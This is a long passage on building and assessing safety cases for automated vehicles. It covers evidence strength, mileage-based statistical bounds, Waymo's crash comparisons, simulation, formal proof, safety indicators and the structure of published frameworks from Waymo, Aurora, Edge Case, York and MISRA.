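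Graydon and Holloway suggested better tests. Different people applying a method to the same argument should get similar results, although a method that always gave "medium" would pass this test. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also receive similar scores. Most importantly, systems whose arguments score highly should have fewer accidents. This would be hard to show, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

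## Evidence: when a result supports a claim

Any calculation of confidence in a safety case starts from figures for the claims at the bottom of the tree, and those figures have to come from evidence. The shuttle's case has two pieces of evidence, the reports on detection and braking. How strongly each report supports a claim depends on what the claim is. The detection report is good evidence that the shuttle detects dummies on a test track, but if none of the dummies held an umbrella, it is very weak evidence that the shuttle detects people holding umbrellas.

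### Data, work products and evidence

Data are recorded observations, such as a log of the distance at which the shuttle first detected each dummy. A work product is a document or file that a development process must produce, such as a test plan or a signed report. Either becomes evidence only when somebody uses it to support a particular claim. This is easy to overlook in ISO 26262, whose 2011 definition, as quoted by Cieslik and colleagues, has evidence "compiled from work products" of the safety activities. A team can therefore file every required document as evidence without asking which claim each one supports.

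Suppose engineers drove the shuttle towards dummies 300 times, and it detected every one from at least 15 metres. Their report could be offered as evidence for any of these claims, which get harder to support further down the table.

| Claim | What could make it false |
| --- | --- |
| The engineers ran the test as planned | Skipped runs or wrong settings |
| In all 300 runs, the shuttle detected the dummy from at least 15 metres | A badly calibrated measuring instrument |
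| The shuttle would do the same in further runs on this track | Luck, or a change to the software |
| The shuttle detects people at the six crossings from at least 15 metres | Anything about real people, weather or streets that the track left out |

In CAE's evidence incorporation step, the report belongs under the claim about the 300 runs. Further steps, each with its own side claim, must connect that claim to the one about the crossings. A case that attaches the report directly to the claim about the crossings shows a single arrow in place of all those steps.

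The choice of tests matters as much as the results. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a table that marks each test case as passed or failed by comparing the result with a reference, such as what a human driver could manage safely. It also addresses how well the test cases cover the ODD, because passing every test doesn't show that the system is safe in a scenario nobody tested.

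Crash reports show that data can be useful without being evidence for a particular claim. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that these reports are valuable for spotting incidents but cannot support safety comparisons by themselves. Several reports may describe the same crash, and early ones may be incomplete or unverified. Most importantly, a company that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so crash counts mean little without a measure of exposure.

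Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, ran into this when they tried to use the reports. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives their estimate that only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they reviewed on public roads would have met the usual threshold for a police report. Of those, 89 involved Waymo and 50 involved Cruise, another robotaxi company. The lower count doesn't show that Cruise was safer, because the researchers could get mileage figures, and so calculate a crash rate, only for Waymo.

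### Comparing a claim with its negation

To check whether a result distinguishes a claim from its negation, one can estimate how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The larger the ratio of the first likelihood to the second, the stronger the evidence for the claim.

Suppose the developer tests the shuttle in the rain with people holding umbrellas and claims that it misses practically none of them, when it actually misses one in 500. A test with 100 people would still produce a perfect score 82 per cent of the time, so a perfect score is only about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as it is at the actual miss rate. With 1,500 people, the chance of a perfect score at the actual miss rate falls to 5 per cent and the ratio rises to 20. A dry-weather test would have a ratio of 1 however many people took part.

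The same result can therefore support one claim fairly well and another poorly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this test to a safety case for AI models from Google DeepMind. The reviewers judged that tests of the models' stealth confirmed a narrow claim moderately, but confirmed only weakly the broader claim that the models lack the stealth that would matter in real use. The ratings are comparative, and the reviewers did not turn them into probabilities that a claim is true.

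### How many miles without a death

For rare events such as road deaths, the same reasoning gives a simple rule. Let r be the chance of a fatal event in any one mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is (1 − r) multiplied by itself N times, which for small r is very close to e^(−rN). Now find the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N

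If a system travels N miles with no events, its developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the event rate is below 3/N per mile. At a rate of 3/N, the chance of seeing no events in that distance would be about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 3/N the 95 per cent upper bound.

NHTSA (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2025. To show that a fleet does better, its developer would need about 273 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). The rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). Using that rate would raise the distance to 303 million miles, but a single quarter is a poor measure of a full year.

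One death doesn't refute the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive to support.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |

The developer must choose a row before starting. If it keeps driving until its results satisfy some row, it gets several chances to pass by luck, and its real confidence is lower than 95 per cent.

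Good systems can also fail the test. A fleet with half the national average death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 273 million miles, and would have only a 22 per cent chance of no deaths. Even a fleet with a tenth of the average death rate would fail about a quarter of the time. Failing to demonstrate safety by mileage is therefore weak evidence that a system is dangerous. Krook and colleagues consider road driving infeasible as the sole source of evidence for all but trivial ODDs.

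### Assumptions behind the bound

The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that the software stays the same, and that the miles driven resemble those the claim covers. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a real fleet.

The shuttle example shows how unrepresentative miles can mislead. The shuttle's measurable claim allows one failure to yield in 10,000 encounters, so supporting the claim takes 30,000 encounters without a failure. At 1,000 a day, a trial with a safety driver aboard would take 30 days. If the developer runs the trial in a dry month, the shuttle has roughly a 74 per cent chance of a clean record, even though its failure rate on wet days is twice the limit. If all 30,000 encounters took place on wet days, the umbrella problem would cause about six failures, and the chance of a clean record would drop to 0.2 per cent.

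Software updates are harder to handle, because developers make them to improve safety. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks would cover 24 million miles with each release. Even without a death, the upper bound for that release would be 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the national rate. The developer can add the miles of earlier releases only by arguing that the new one is at least as safe. In CAE that is a substitution step, and its side claim needs its own evidence, such as tests showing that the update affected only parking.

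Risk also varies by hour and place, and failures can cluster. An error in a shared map might send every vehicle in a fleet the wrong way through the same junction on the same morning. If the test miles cover the conditions in the right proportions, the bound is still a reasonable guide to the average rate. But because failures can cluster, a million miles provide less information than the formula implies.

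### What Waymo's crash record supports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost exactly the distance the rule requires for deaths, but it is of little use because the rule also requires a record without deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Waymo says this is because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison in the areas where it drives. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark, since it includes freeways and rural roads.

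Waymo compares its record with police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it has published.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
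| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

The comparison must use the same units for robotaxis and ordinary cars. Suppose two ordinary cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and hits an ordinary car, its fleet has one crash in 100 miles. The robotaxi looks twice as dangerous if its rate is compared with the ordinary cars' one crash in 200 miles, even though each of these vehicles crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and ordinary cars.

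People have reasonably questioned these figures. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for that. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the figures for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, because they have fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, and it shows why it helps to have two measures with different weaknesses.

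Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which new cars look safer than old ones regardless of who drives them. This effect is harder to remove from crash statistics, but insurance data help. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's vehicles than for human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for recent human-driven models. So newer equipment explains little of the reduction, at least in that smaller sample.

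IIHS, which is not part of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars were 91 per cent less likely to run into the vehicle in front, but only 40 per cent less likely to be hit from behind. One would expect this difference if Waymo's software controls its own car but not the other vehicle.

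Together, these results strongly support the claim that Waymo's fleet had fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes per mile than the average for human-driven vehicles on surface streets in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. This is a claim about positive risk balance, and few developers of any technology have evidence this good for such a claim.

Claims about a new software release, driving in snow or a new city need other evidence. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, so the record is weak evidence about one that went out last week. The cities it covers have no appreciable snow. The 82 per cent reduction cannot be applied to a new city, because it depends on how often human drivers crash there. Waymo's injury crash rate is almost the same in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix,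 so the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix.

The record also can't show that Waymo matches a careful and competent driver. Waymo assesses collision avoidance using a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so there is no crash rate to compare with.

Before Waymo releases a version of its software, it claims in its safety case that the system is "safe enough". It says the crash comparison doesn't establish that claim, and treats the crash record as a later check on whether its methods work. This is the right order, because crash statistics arrive only after the public has taken the risk, and somebody has to decide beforehand that the risk is acceptable.

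### Simulation

A simulator can put the shuttle through 100,000 encounters overnight, but the results are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the simulator accurately models what the claim depends on.

For the claim about stopping distance, the simulator has to reproduce the brakes, tyres and road. The developer can check this by running the same trials on the track. If the simulator predicts 9 metres on a dry road and the shuttle takes 9.1, the simulator is probably good enough for dry roads. If it predicts 9.5 metres on a wet road and the shuttle takes 11, the developer shouldn't use it for wet roads, however well it did on dry ones. Neither comparison tests detection. The simulator could predict stopping distances to within a few centimetres but draw umbrellas so crudely that the detector responds to them quite differently than it does to real ones.

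The simulated people have to behave realistically too. If a simulated pedestrian always waits until the shuttle has stopped, the shuttle will pass tests that it would fail with a distracted teenager. The choice of scenarios is another source of error. Crashes that engineers generate from near-crashes and everyday driving can be much milder than real ones, which makes an emergency braking system look better than it is.

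Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the system avoids mistakes that kill people. But Krook and colleagues point out that analyses of human accidents give no insight into situations that human drivers already handle safely, and a robotaxi might cause a crash in one of those. To support a claim about total deaths, Waymo would need to simulate ordinary driving as well.

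Regulators are still working out what to require of such evidence. In October 2026 the European Commission gave a UN working group an overview of virtual, track and road testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues international vehicle rules, the overview listed testing the suitability of safety cases and generating evidence among the items needing further work.

### Formal proof

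A formal proof covers every possible situation included in its model, while tests cover only a sample. For example, a proof might show that the shuttle always stops before a crossing when a person is there, provided that it never exceeds 20 kilometres an hour, detects the person from at least 15 metres away, starts braking within half a second and slows by at least 2.5 metres per second squared. The proof holds for every combination of speed and deceleration within those limits. There are infinitely many, so no series of trials could test them all.

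Krook and colleagues apply this idea to the gap between requirements for the whole vehicle and requirements for its parts. They write a formal model of how the vehicle senses, plans and acts in its surroundings, and a computer checks a proof that the model can't violate the safety requirement. The model of each part then becomes that part's specification. For example, if the planning software requests a certain deceleration, the brakes must deliver at least that much. Engineers can often check such an assumption separately. Testing the brakes on an empty track, without the planning software, takes far less work than testing the whole vehicle in traffic.

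No part is perfect, so Krook and colleagues also allow for broken assumptions. In their example, based on Swedish accident data, the vehicle may hit a pedestrian at under 10 kilometres an hour no more than once in 100,000 hours, and at over 40 kilometres an hour no more than once in a billion hours. If a pedestrian gets in the way once every 1,000 hours, at most one such incident in 100 may end in a slow collision, and at most one in a million in a fast one. The developer divides these allowances among the parts to limit how often each may fall short of its model.

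The proof is about as certain as engineering evidence gets, but it applies only to the model. If wet leaves cut the shuttle's deceleration to 1.2 metres per second squared, it would travel 15.6 metres and stop 60 centimetres inside the crossing, even though every line of the proof remained correct. The umbrella problem undermines the assumption about detection in the same way. In a safety case, the proof should therefore support the side claim that the parts together are enough, while tests and records support the assumptions. The developer can also use the list of assumptions to see exactly what to test. But this doesn't help if someone leaves out a fact that matters, such as the possibility that a person steps out from behind a van five metres ahead.

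### Indicators that warn before a crash

A small fleet has too few crashes to learn from. To show that the shuttle injures someone less than once every ten years, the town would need 30 years of service without an injury. TRL, a British transport research company, recognises this difficulty with low-speed automated vehicles and proposes also counting near-collisions and lesser events, in seven categories.

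A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement of how safely a system is working in service. Lagging indicators record harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators record warning signs, such as hard braking or driving too close to the vehicle in front. Leading indicators produce far more data, but they are evidence about harm only if they correlate with it.

The European Commission tested this for several indicators and reported the results in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, researchers used SHRP2, a large set of recordings from ordinary Americans' cars that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that an indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal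 driving, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883. Time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction, scored 0.832.

These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that a single alarm means very little. With an AUC of 0.883, a threshold could catch 80 per cent of crashes while wrongly flagging 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, that threshold would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every crash it caught. The trend would be more useful to an operator. If short gaps became twice as common after a software update, that would be worth investigating even if each one was harmless.

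The indicators also may not transfer to driverless vehicles, because the drivers in the recordings were human. A gap that is dangerous for a tired person might be safe for a computer that reacts in a fraction of the time, and a computer may fail in ways that no measure of distance detects. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other datasets and to field data. Until someone has tested the indicators on driverless vehicles, they are better evidence that something has changed than of any particular rate of injury.

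Indicators can also be used to check the safety case itself. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) reports a recommendation to attach them to individual claims, to check whether the underlying assumptions still hold. The shuttle's case assumes that no parked vehicle hides people waiting at a crossing. Its cameras could count the vehicles parked near the six crossings each day. If the count is zero for months and then a new bakery brings delivery vans every morning, the operator learns that the assumption no longer holds before the shuttle has hit anyone.

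### Waymo's method of scoring

A company with hundreds of claims and thousands of documents needs a routine for finding the weak parts of its safety case. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Waymo, which the engineering society SAE International published in April 2026. Assessors work from the bottom of the case up and rate each claim for procedural support and implementation support. The first rating covers whether the company has a written process behind the claim, and the second covers whether records show that people followed it. The assessors then rate the status of each piece of evidence separately.

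The method has its own detailed scoring tables, but a simpler scale, made up for the shuttle, is enough to show the principle: 0 for none, 1 for partial and 2 for full. For evidence, 2 means that the item is complete, approved and up to date. The claim is "The shuttle with software release 3.2 detects anyone on or waiting at a crossing from at least 15 metres away."

| What the assessor rates | What the assessor finds | Score |
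| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural support | The written test procedure covers distance and lighting, but not rain | 1 |
| Implementation support | Logs show that engineers followed the procedure in all 300 runs | 2 |
| Status of the detection report | Complete and approved, but for release 3.1 | 1 |

It makes sense to keep the ratings separate because they lead to different repairs. The developer has to add rain to the procedure and repeat the tests with release 3.2. A single score of "fairly good" would have hidden both tasks, just as averaging confidence across claims can hide a badly supported claim about one hazard.

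A claim can be false even if its evidence gets high scores. Suppose the developer adds rain to the procedure, repeats all the runs with release 3.2 and approves a new report. Every score is now 2, but if the dummies still have no umbrellas, the shuttle is exactly as dangerous on wet days as before. An assessor who checked only that the engineers followed the procedure would give full marks to tests in which the shuttle detected people from 12 metres. Someone has to read the result and ask whether it would have been different if the claim were false.

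Schnelle and colleagues call the method inconclusive on its own and present it as a starting point for judging the credibility of a whole case. They intend the results mainly for internal decisions about what to improve. The intended use matters because the developer is scoring itself. An honest low score helps managers decide where to spend money, but if a regulator asked for the scores, the same staff would have a reason to score generously.

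Outside review can help with part of this problem. Waymo (2025) reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case, reviewed its policies and interviewed its staff. The audit found that the programme follows an industry guide to assessing safety cases and meets ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2. That is good evidence that Waymo has a process and applies it. But the standard sets no requirements for the quality of a case's contents, so the audit does not show whether a given test report supports the claim above it. A stronger check would be to have outside engineers score a sample of the claims without seeing Waymo's own scores, then publish how often the two sets agreed.

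## How published safety cases for driverless vehicles are organised

A developer with hundreds of claims has to group them, and the grouping affects which problems a reviewer is likely to notice. Two companies that run driverless vehicles have published how they do it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's framework for its robotaxi service. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the United States, took over its framework from Uber ATG, Uber's former self-driving division. Uber ATG had released it under a Creative Commons licence in July 2019, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains how Aurora uses it.

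Four other frameworks are for anyone to use. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) is a template from Edge Case Research, a safety consultancy in Pittsburgh. The University of York's method, SACE, covers autonomous systems of any kind, and its current version is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). MISRA, a motor industry consortium, published *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), which treats personal transport as a service. Loba and colleagues, who separated the safety case from its argumentation, derived a structure for the argumentation from ten requirements.

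| Framework | Top claim | First split | Compliance with standards | After a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | The robotaxi service poses no unreasonable risk | Architectural, behavioural and in-service operational hazards | Spread across all branches | New readiness review |
| Aurora | Its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads | Proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient, trustworthy | Mainly under "trustworthy" | New evidence, or a newly tailored case |
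| Open Autonomy | The driving system is safe enough in its ODD | Organisation, engineering, operation | Mainly under engineering | Software traces the affected claims |
| SACE | The system is sufficiently safe for its entire life | Inside and outside its operating context | In the ordinary safety process that SACE adds to | Outside its scope once the system is in service |
| MISRA | All appropriate measures have been taken to prevent harm | Vehicle, occupants, roads and supporting services | Context for the top claim | Life-cycle model |
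| Requirement-based | The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | Product, process, context, soundness | Under process | Three kinds of update |

### What the top claims cover

Waymo's claim covers the whole service, including dispatching, roadside help and remote assistance, in which staff advise a car while its software keeps driving. Open Autonomy's top claim covers only the driving system, so Wagner and Carlan want each case to have an interface that lists its assumptions about the rest of the vehicle and the guarantees it provides in return. The vehicle's manufacturer can then fit the case into a larger one.

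MISRA's top claim is the widest. It is the only one that clearly covers harm caused by a failed traffic light on the shuttle's route as well as harm caused by the vehicle. But it is also a claim about diligence, so even after a fatal crash an operator could show that everyone involved had taken all appropriate measures. MISRA chose that phrase because road authorities, vehicle makers and others have no common approach to avoiding harm. It left out the concept of risk, which it thinks is necessary only once product standards apply.

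### The first split

Waymo groups hazards by their source. A blind spot caused by a badly placed sensor is architectural, driving too close to other road users is behavioural, and an intruder getting into the car is an in-service operational hazard. The groups overlap, and Favarò and colleagues say they were useful for organising work across Waymo's teams. That is a sensible reason to use them, but a hazard may not fall within one team's work.

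Aurora's five principles cover both the vehicle and the company. "Proficient", "fail-safe" and "resilient" describe the vehicle in normal driving, after a fault, and during misuse or unavoidable events, respectively. "Trustworthy" describes the company, and "continuously improving" describes both. Wagner and Carlan separate the two more clearly with three pillars, "Live It Right", "Engineer It Right" and "Operate It Right". The first covers the organisation's safety culture and management, which a reader has to trust before trusting the rest.

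York's split is the easiest to defend, because a system is always either inside its defined operating context or outside it. A shuttle caught in a snow shower belongs in the outside branch, as does one under manual control. The next level is harder to defend, because there the developer claims to have dealt with every hazardous scenario inside the context. Hawkins and colleagues require a separate argument that the list of scenarios is complete and correct.

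MISRA splits the claim among the parties to the service. It warns that all three lower claims could be true while the top claim is false, because one party may have made a wrong assumption about another's work. For example, the shuttle's developer might assume that the council repaints the crossings every year, while the council assumes that the shuttle can manage without paint. No organisation is responsible for comparing the two assumptions. MISRA doubts that contracts between all the parties would be practical, and suggests that each party at least publish its important assumptions.

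Loba and colleagues divide the argument about risk into a product argument, that the vehicle meets its risk criteria, and a process argument, that the organisation is capable of building such a vehicle. A contextualisation argument explains the system and its vocabulary to outsiders, and a soundness argument covers how the safety case's authors dealt with doubts, for example through independent reviews. They criticise earlier frameworks for giving no evident reason for their structure. Their own framework links its branches to requirements, so a reader who disagrees with a branch can at least find and dispute the requirement behind it. Eight of the ten requirements come from existing literature, so the framework probably also omits any topic that the whole field has overlooked.

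### How Waymo looks for gaps

Within behavioural hazards, Waymo has a more systematic way to find holes in its case. An acceptance criterion states what must hold for a risk to be acceptable, and Favarò and colleagues classify each one by five attributes:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the vehicle starts a conflict or responds to one
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
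- whether the driving system is working normally or is degraded
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to overall rates

Leaving severity aside, the other four attributes give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Waymo's collision avoidance tests, which compare its system with a model of an attentive driver, cover only one. They test whether a fully working system avoids collisions when somebody else starts the conflict, and Waymo judges the result on overall rates. The shuttle could do very well on such a test and still be prone to starting conflicts. Listing the combinations shows which ones the tests don't cover, and Waymo can assign other methods to those.

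The grid can't show whether these are the right attributes. Weather isn't one of them, so the developer could mark a combination as covered and still miss the shuttle's umbrella problem.

Waymo also applies what it calls a case credibility assessment. For each testing method, it writes one subclaim that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and another that the method gives credible evidence of meeting it. It assesses the argument from the top down, by considering whether the criteria together are enough to support the main goal, and the evidence from the bottom up, by considering how rigorous each method was and how much it covered. Internal audits provide some confidence that staff follow the processes.

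The argument is in tables of ordinary prose, not a diagram. One column is for limitations and another is for counter-arguments, where authors record the alternatives they rejected and why. Favarò and colleagues added these columns to combat confirmation bias. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has warned that tree diagrams can encourage this bias. Safety experts who didn't develop the testing methods write the case, and the methods' owners check it for accuracy. Another internal reviewer then looks for bias. This arrangement is good for catching mistakes, but everyone involved at that stage works for Waymo.

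### Where compliance with standards belongs

Waymo uses ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 to identify hazards in all three of its groups, so a reviewer checking compliance with ISO 26262 would have to look through the whole safety case. In Aurora's case, the reviewer would naturally start with a claim under "trustworthy" that the company continually reviews prevailing standards and documents its adherence to them. The claim deliberately names no standards, so that Aurora can retire an outdated one without rewriting the argument. This wording could also let a company drop an inconvenient standard without changing the diagram. Beuse and Lieu partly address this by expecting further evidence, under "proficient", of how the standards led to particular design requirements.

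Wagner and Carlan rely on the documents that safety standards require and on independent assessments of whether the manufacturer followed those standards. Most of this material is in the engineering pillar, which draws heavily on MIL-STD-882E, an American defence standard for system safety. Loba and colleagues place compliance with law and conformance to voluntary standards under the process argument, reasoning that adherence helps to show whether a development process is suitable. Earlier authors had kept compliance and conformance separate from that argument.

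Compliance with most standards seems to be evidence about how a vehicle was developed rather than how it behaves. If a driverless shuttle's developer followed every procedure in ISO 26262, that would be good evidence about its engineers' work but little evidence about how the shuttle responds to people carrying umbrellas. Some rules do test the vehicle itself. American federal motor vehicle safety standards include test procedures with pass or fail criteria, so passing one of these tests is evidence about the product.

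MISRA's choice is riskier because it makes compliance with standards part of the definition of "appropriate measures", which is attached to the top claim as context. Reviewers tend to challenge context less than claims. If the standards turned out to be inadequate, the developer would still have met the definition, and nothing in the diagram would be false.

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases themselves. Uber ATG published its framework before the standard came out in 2020 and did not claim to conform to it. An assessor could still count how many of the standard's clauses the framework covers, but the percentage would be hard to interpret. A framework that covered 90 of 100 clauses would score 90% whether the missing ten concerned paperwork or pedestrians. A company that published only its upper claims would also score worse than one that published the same case in full. UL 4600 deliberately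 leaves out road tests with a human supervisor aboard, so Aurora had to write its own claims for them, and those claims would not raise its score however much they contributed to safety.

### Updating the case

Waymo reviews readiness for a specific combination of vehicle, operations, operational design domain (ODD) and scale of deployment. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* lists a new city and a new type of vehicle as reasons to reassess risk. Waymo delays approval if the system misses a target.

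Aurora keeps one master set of claims and selects from it for each use. In the case for lorries with a safety driver, Aurora emphasises how it hires, trains and certifies drivers. For driverless lorries, it removes the claims about drivers and adds others, such as the claim that the lorry can bring itself to a safe state after a fault. Beuse and Lieu expect evidence about the product to change more often than evidence about the company's processes.

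Wagner and Carlan go furthest in automating updates. Their "live safety case" links each claim to the latest version of its evidence and uses safety performance indicators to warn when a claim may have become false. When something changes, software identifies the affected claims. If the shuttle moved from release 3.2 to 3.3, the software should flag the claim about detecting pedestrians from 15 metres, because the detection report is for release 3.2.

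That works only for connections somebody has recorded. If nobody recorded that the braking report depends on the type of tyre, the operator could fit cheaper tyres without triggering a warning. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that specifying the indicators and automating the analysis are difficult and will take companies time.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a life cycle for the safety argument. The people writing the argument start from a general template, called the baseline. As the design develops, they fill in the template's blanks, remove branches that don't apply and add missing ones. After deployment, they monitor whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

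Their worked example is a driverless lorry whose ODD excludes heavy snow. Suppose an indicator shows that the lorry fails to recognise heavy snow 3 per cent of the time, when the limit is 1 per cent. The developer can respond in three ways:

- It can recalibrate the indicator, if the original limit rested on a poor assumption.
- It can change the lorry or its ODD, and revise the argument to match.
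- It can correct the template too, if the problem would affect future projects.

Recalibration is the easiest option, so a company in a hurry could choose it for the wrong reason. Raising the limit to 4 per cent would stop the warning, but the lorry would still be driving in weather it couldn't handle. Loba and colleagues recognise that missed snowfall can directly increase the risk, so the developer should have to justify a looser limit as carefully as it justified the first one.

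SACE has the largest mismatch between its top claim and its guidance on changes. The claim covers the system's "entire operational life", but the activities SACE describes all take place before deployment. A developer who used only SACE would have no procedure for deciding whether a new release had invalidated the case.

### What is public and what is not

Favarò and colleagues describe their work as a methods paper and do not publish Waymo's safety case. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Safety Research* in 2026, and its title describes an approach for automated driving systems in general.

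Aurora publishes the top four levels of its safety case framework on a page last marked as updated in January 2023. Aurora says the full framework has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. The public therefore sees mostly general statements that few people would dispute, such as that a vehicle should be safe when something breaks. The harder claims, about how often things break and what the lorry then does, are in the lower levels.

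In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case to audit its safety case. Aurora describes the audit as an evaluation of the case's organisation and claims against federal safety elements and industry standards. Knowing that the claims cover the expected topics is useful, but it doesn't establish that the lorries satisfy those claims. Wagner and Carlan report that Edge Case had also reviewed Uber ATG's framework before its publication. Edge Case knew the structure well, but an assessor from another tradition might have been more likely to question that structure.

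Wagner and Carlan publish nine levels of Open Autonomy's argument because they believe safety should be a precondition for deployment rather than a competitive advantage. Edge Case withholds its templates for evidence documents, which are probably what a small developer would find most useful. It planned to release some of its lower-level argument patterns later. Loba and colleagues publish their structure and the short snow example, but not the detailed GSN model for automated lorries on which they based it. They are preparing a longer article with a full framework and a more complete example.

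York and MISRA have no vehicle of their own whose details they need to keep secret. York's licence lets anyone copy its guidance, but distributing an altered version requires permission. Version 1.1 of the guidance, issued on 27 July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage, the last of SACE's eight, and leaves the overall method much as it was in 2022. MISRA had no plans to develop its service model further, but intended to use the relevant assumptions in later papers on automated vehicles.

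### The same evidence in different branches

Remote assistance shows why the first split matters. Suppose a delivery van parked beside one of the shuttle's crossings hides the kerb. The shuttle stops and signals for help. An assistant in a control room checks the view from a street camera, sees nobody and tells the shuttle that the crossing is clear.

The developer has three pieces of evidence about this arrangement. Training records show that every assistant can spot pedestrians on live video. Software tests show that the shuttle never moves off until an assistant tells it the crossing is clear. A network log shows that for one request in 200, the video reaches the control room at least two seconds late.

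A woman walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 2.8 metres in two seconds, enough to take her from the pavement to the front of the van. The assistant sees an empty kerb, and the shuttle sets off just as she steps out. All three documents are accurate, but only someone who reads them together can see the danger.

None of the frameworks specifies where these three documents go, but their first splits suggest the following places.

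| Framework | Training records | Software tests | Network log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | In-service operational | Behavioural | Architectural or in-service operational |
| Aurora | Trustworthy | Proficient | Fail-safe |
| Open Autonomy | Live It Right | Engineer It Right | Operate It Right |
| SACE | Inside or outside the context | Inside or outside the context | Inside or outside the context |
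| MISRA | Supporting services | Vehicle | Supporting services |
| Requirement-based | Process | Product | Product |

In Aurora's structure, the documents could be split across three branches. Beuse and Lieu want each claim to have a single owner, and they describe how hard it is to choose one when several departments contribute. Even if every owner did a perfect job, the person responsible for "fail-safe" might regard a two-second delay as harmless because the connection never failed, and might not know that the training had used live video.

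MISRA's split puts the training records next to the network log, so an assessor has a good chance of noticing that the assistants trained under better conditions than they work in. The assessor is less likely to notice that the shuttle's software treats every answer as current, because the software tests are under the vehicle claim. In the requirement-based structure, an assessor of the product argument could see that the software accepts an answer based on late video, but might assume that the assistants had learned to allow for the delay.

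Under SACE, where the three documents belong depends on whether asking for help counts as autonomous operation. If it does, all three belong inside the operating context, where an assessor can compare them. If the developer treats it as a human taking control, they go in the branch for operation outside that context. An assessor who reviewed only the inside branch would then see that a shuttle stops correctly at a blocked crossing, but might never learn how it gets moving again.

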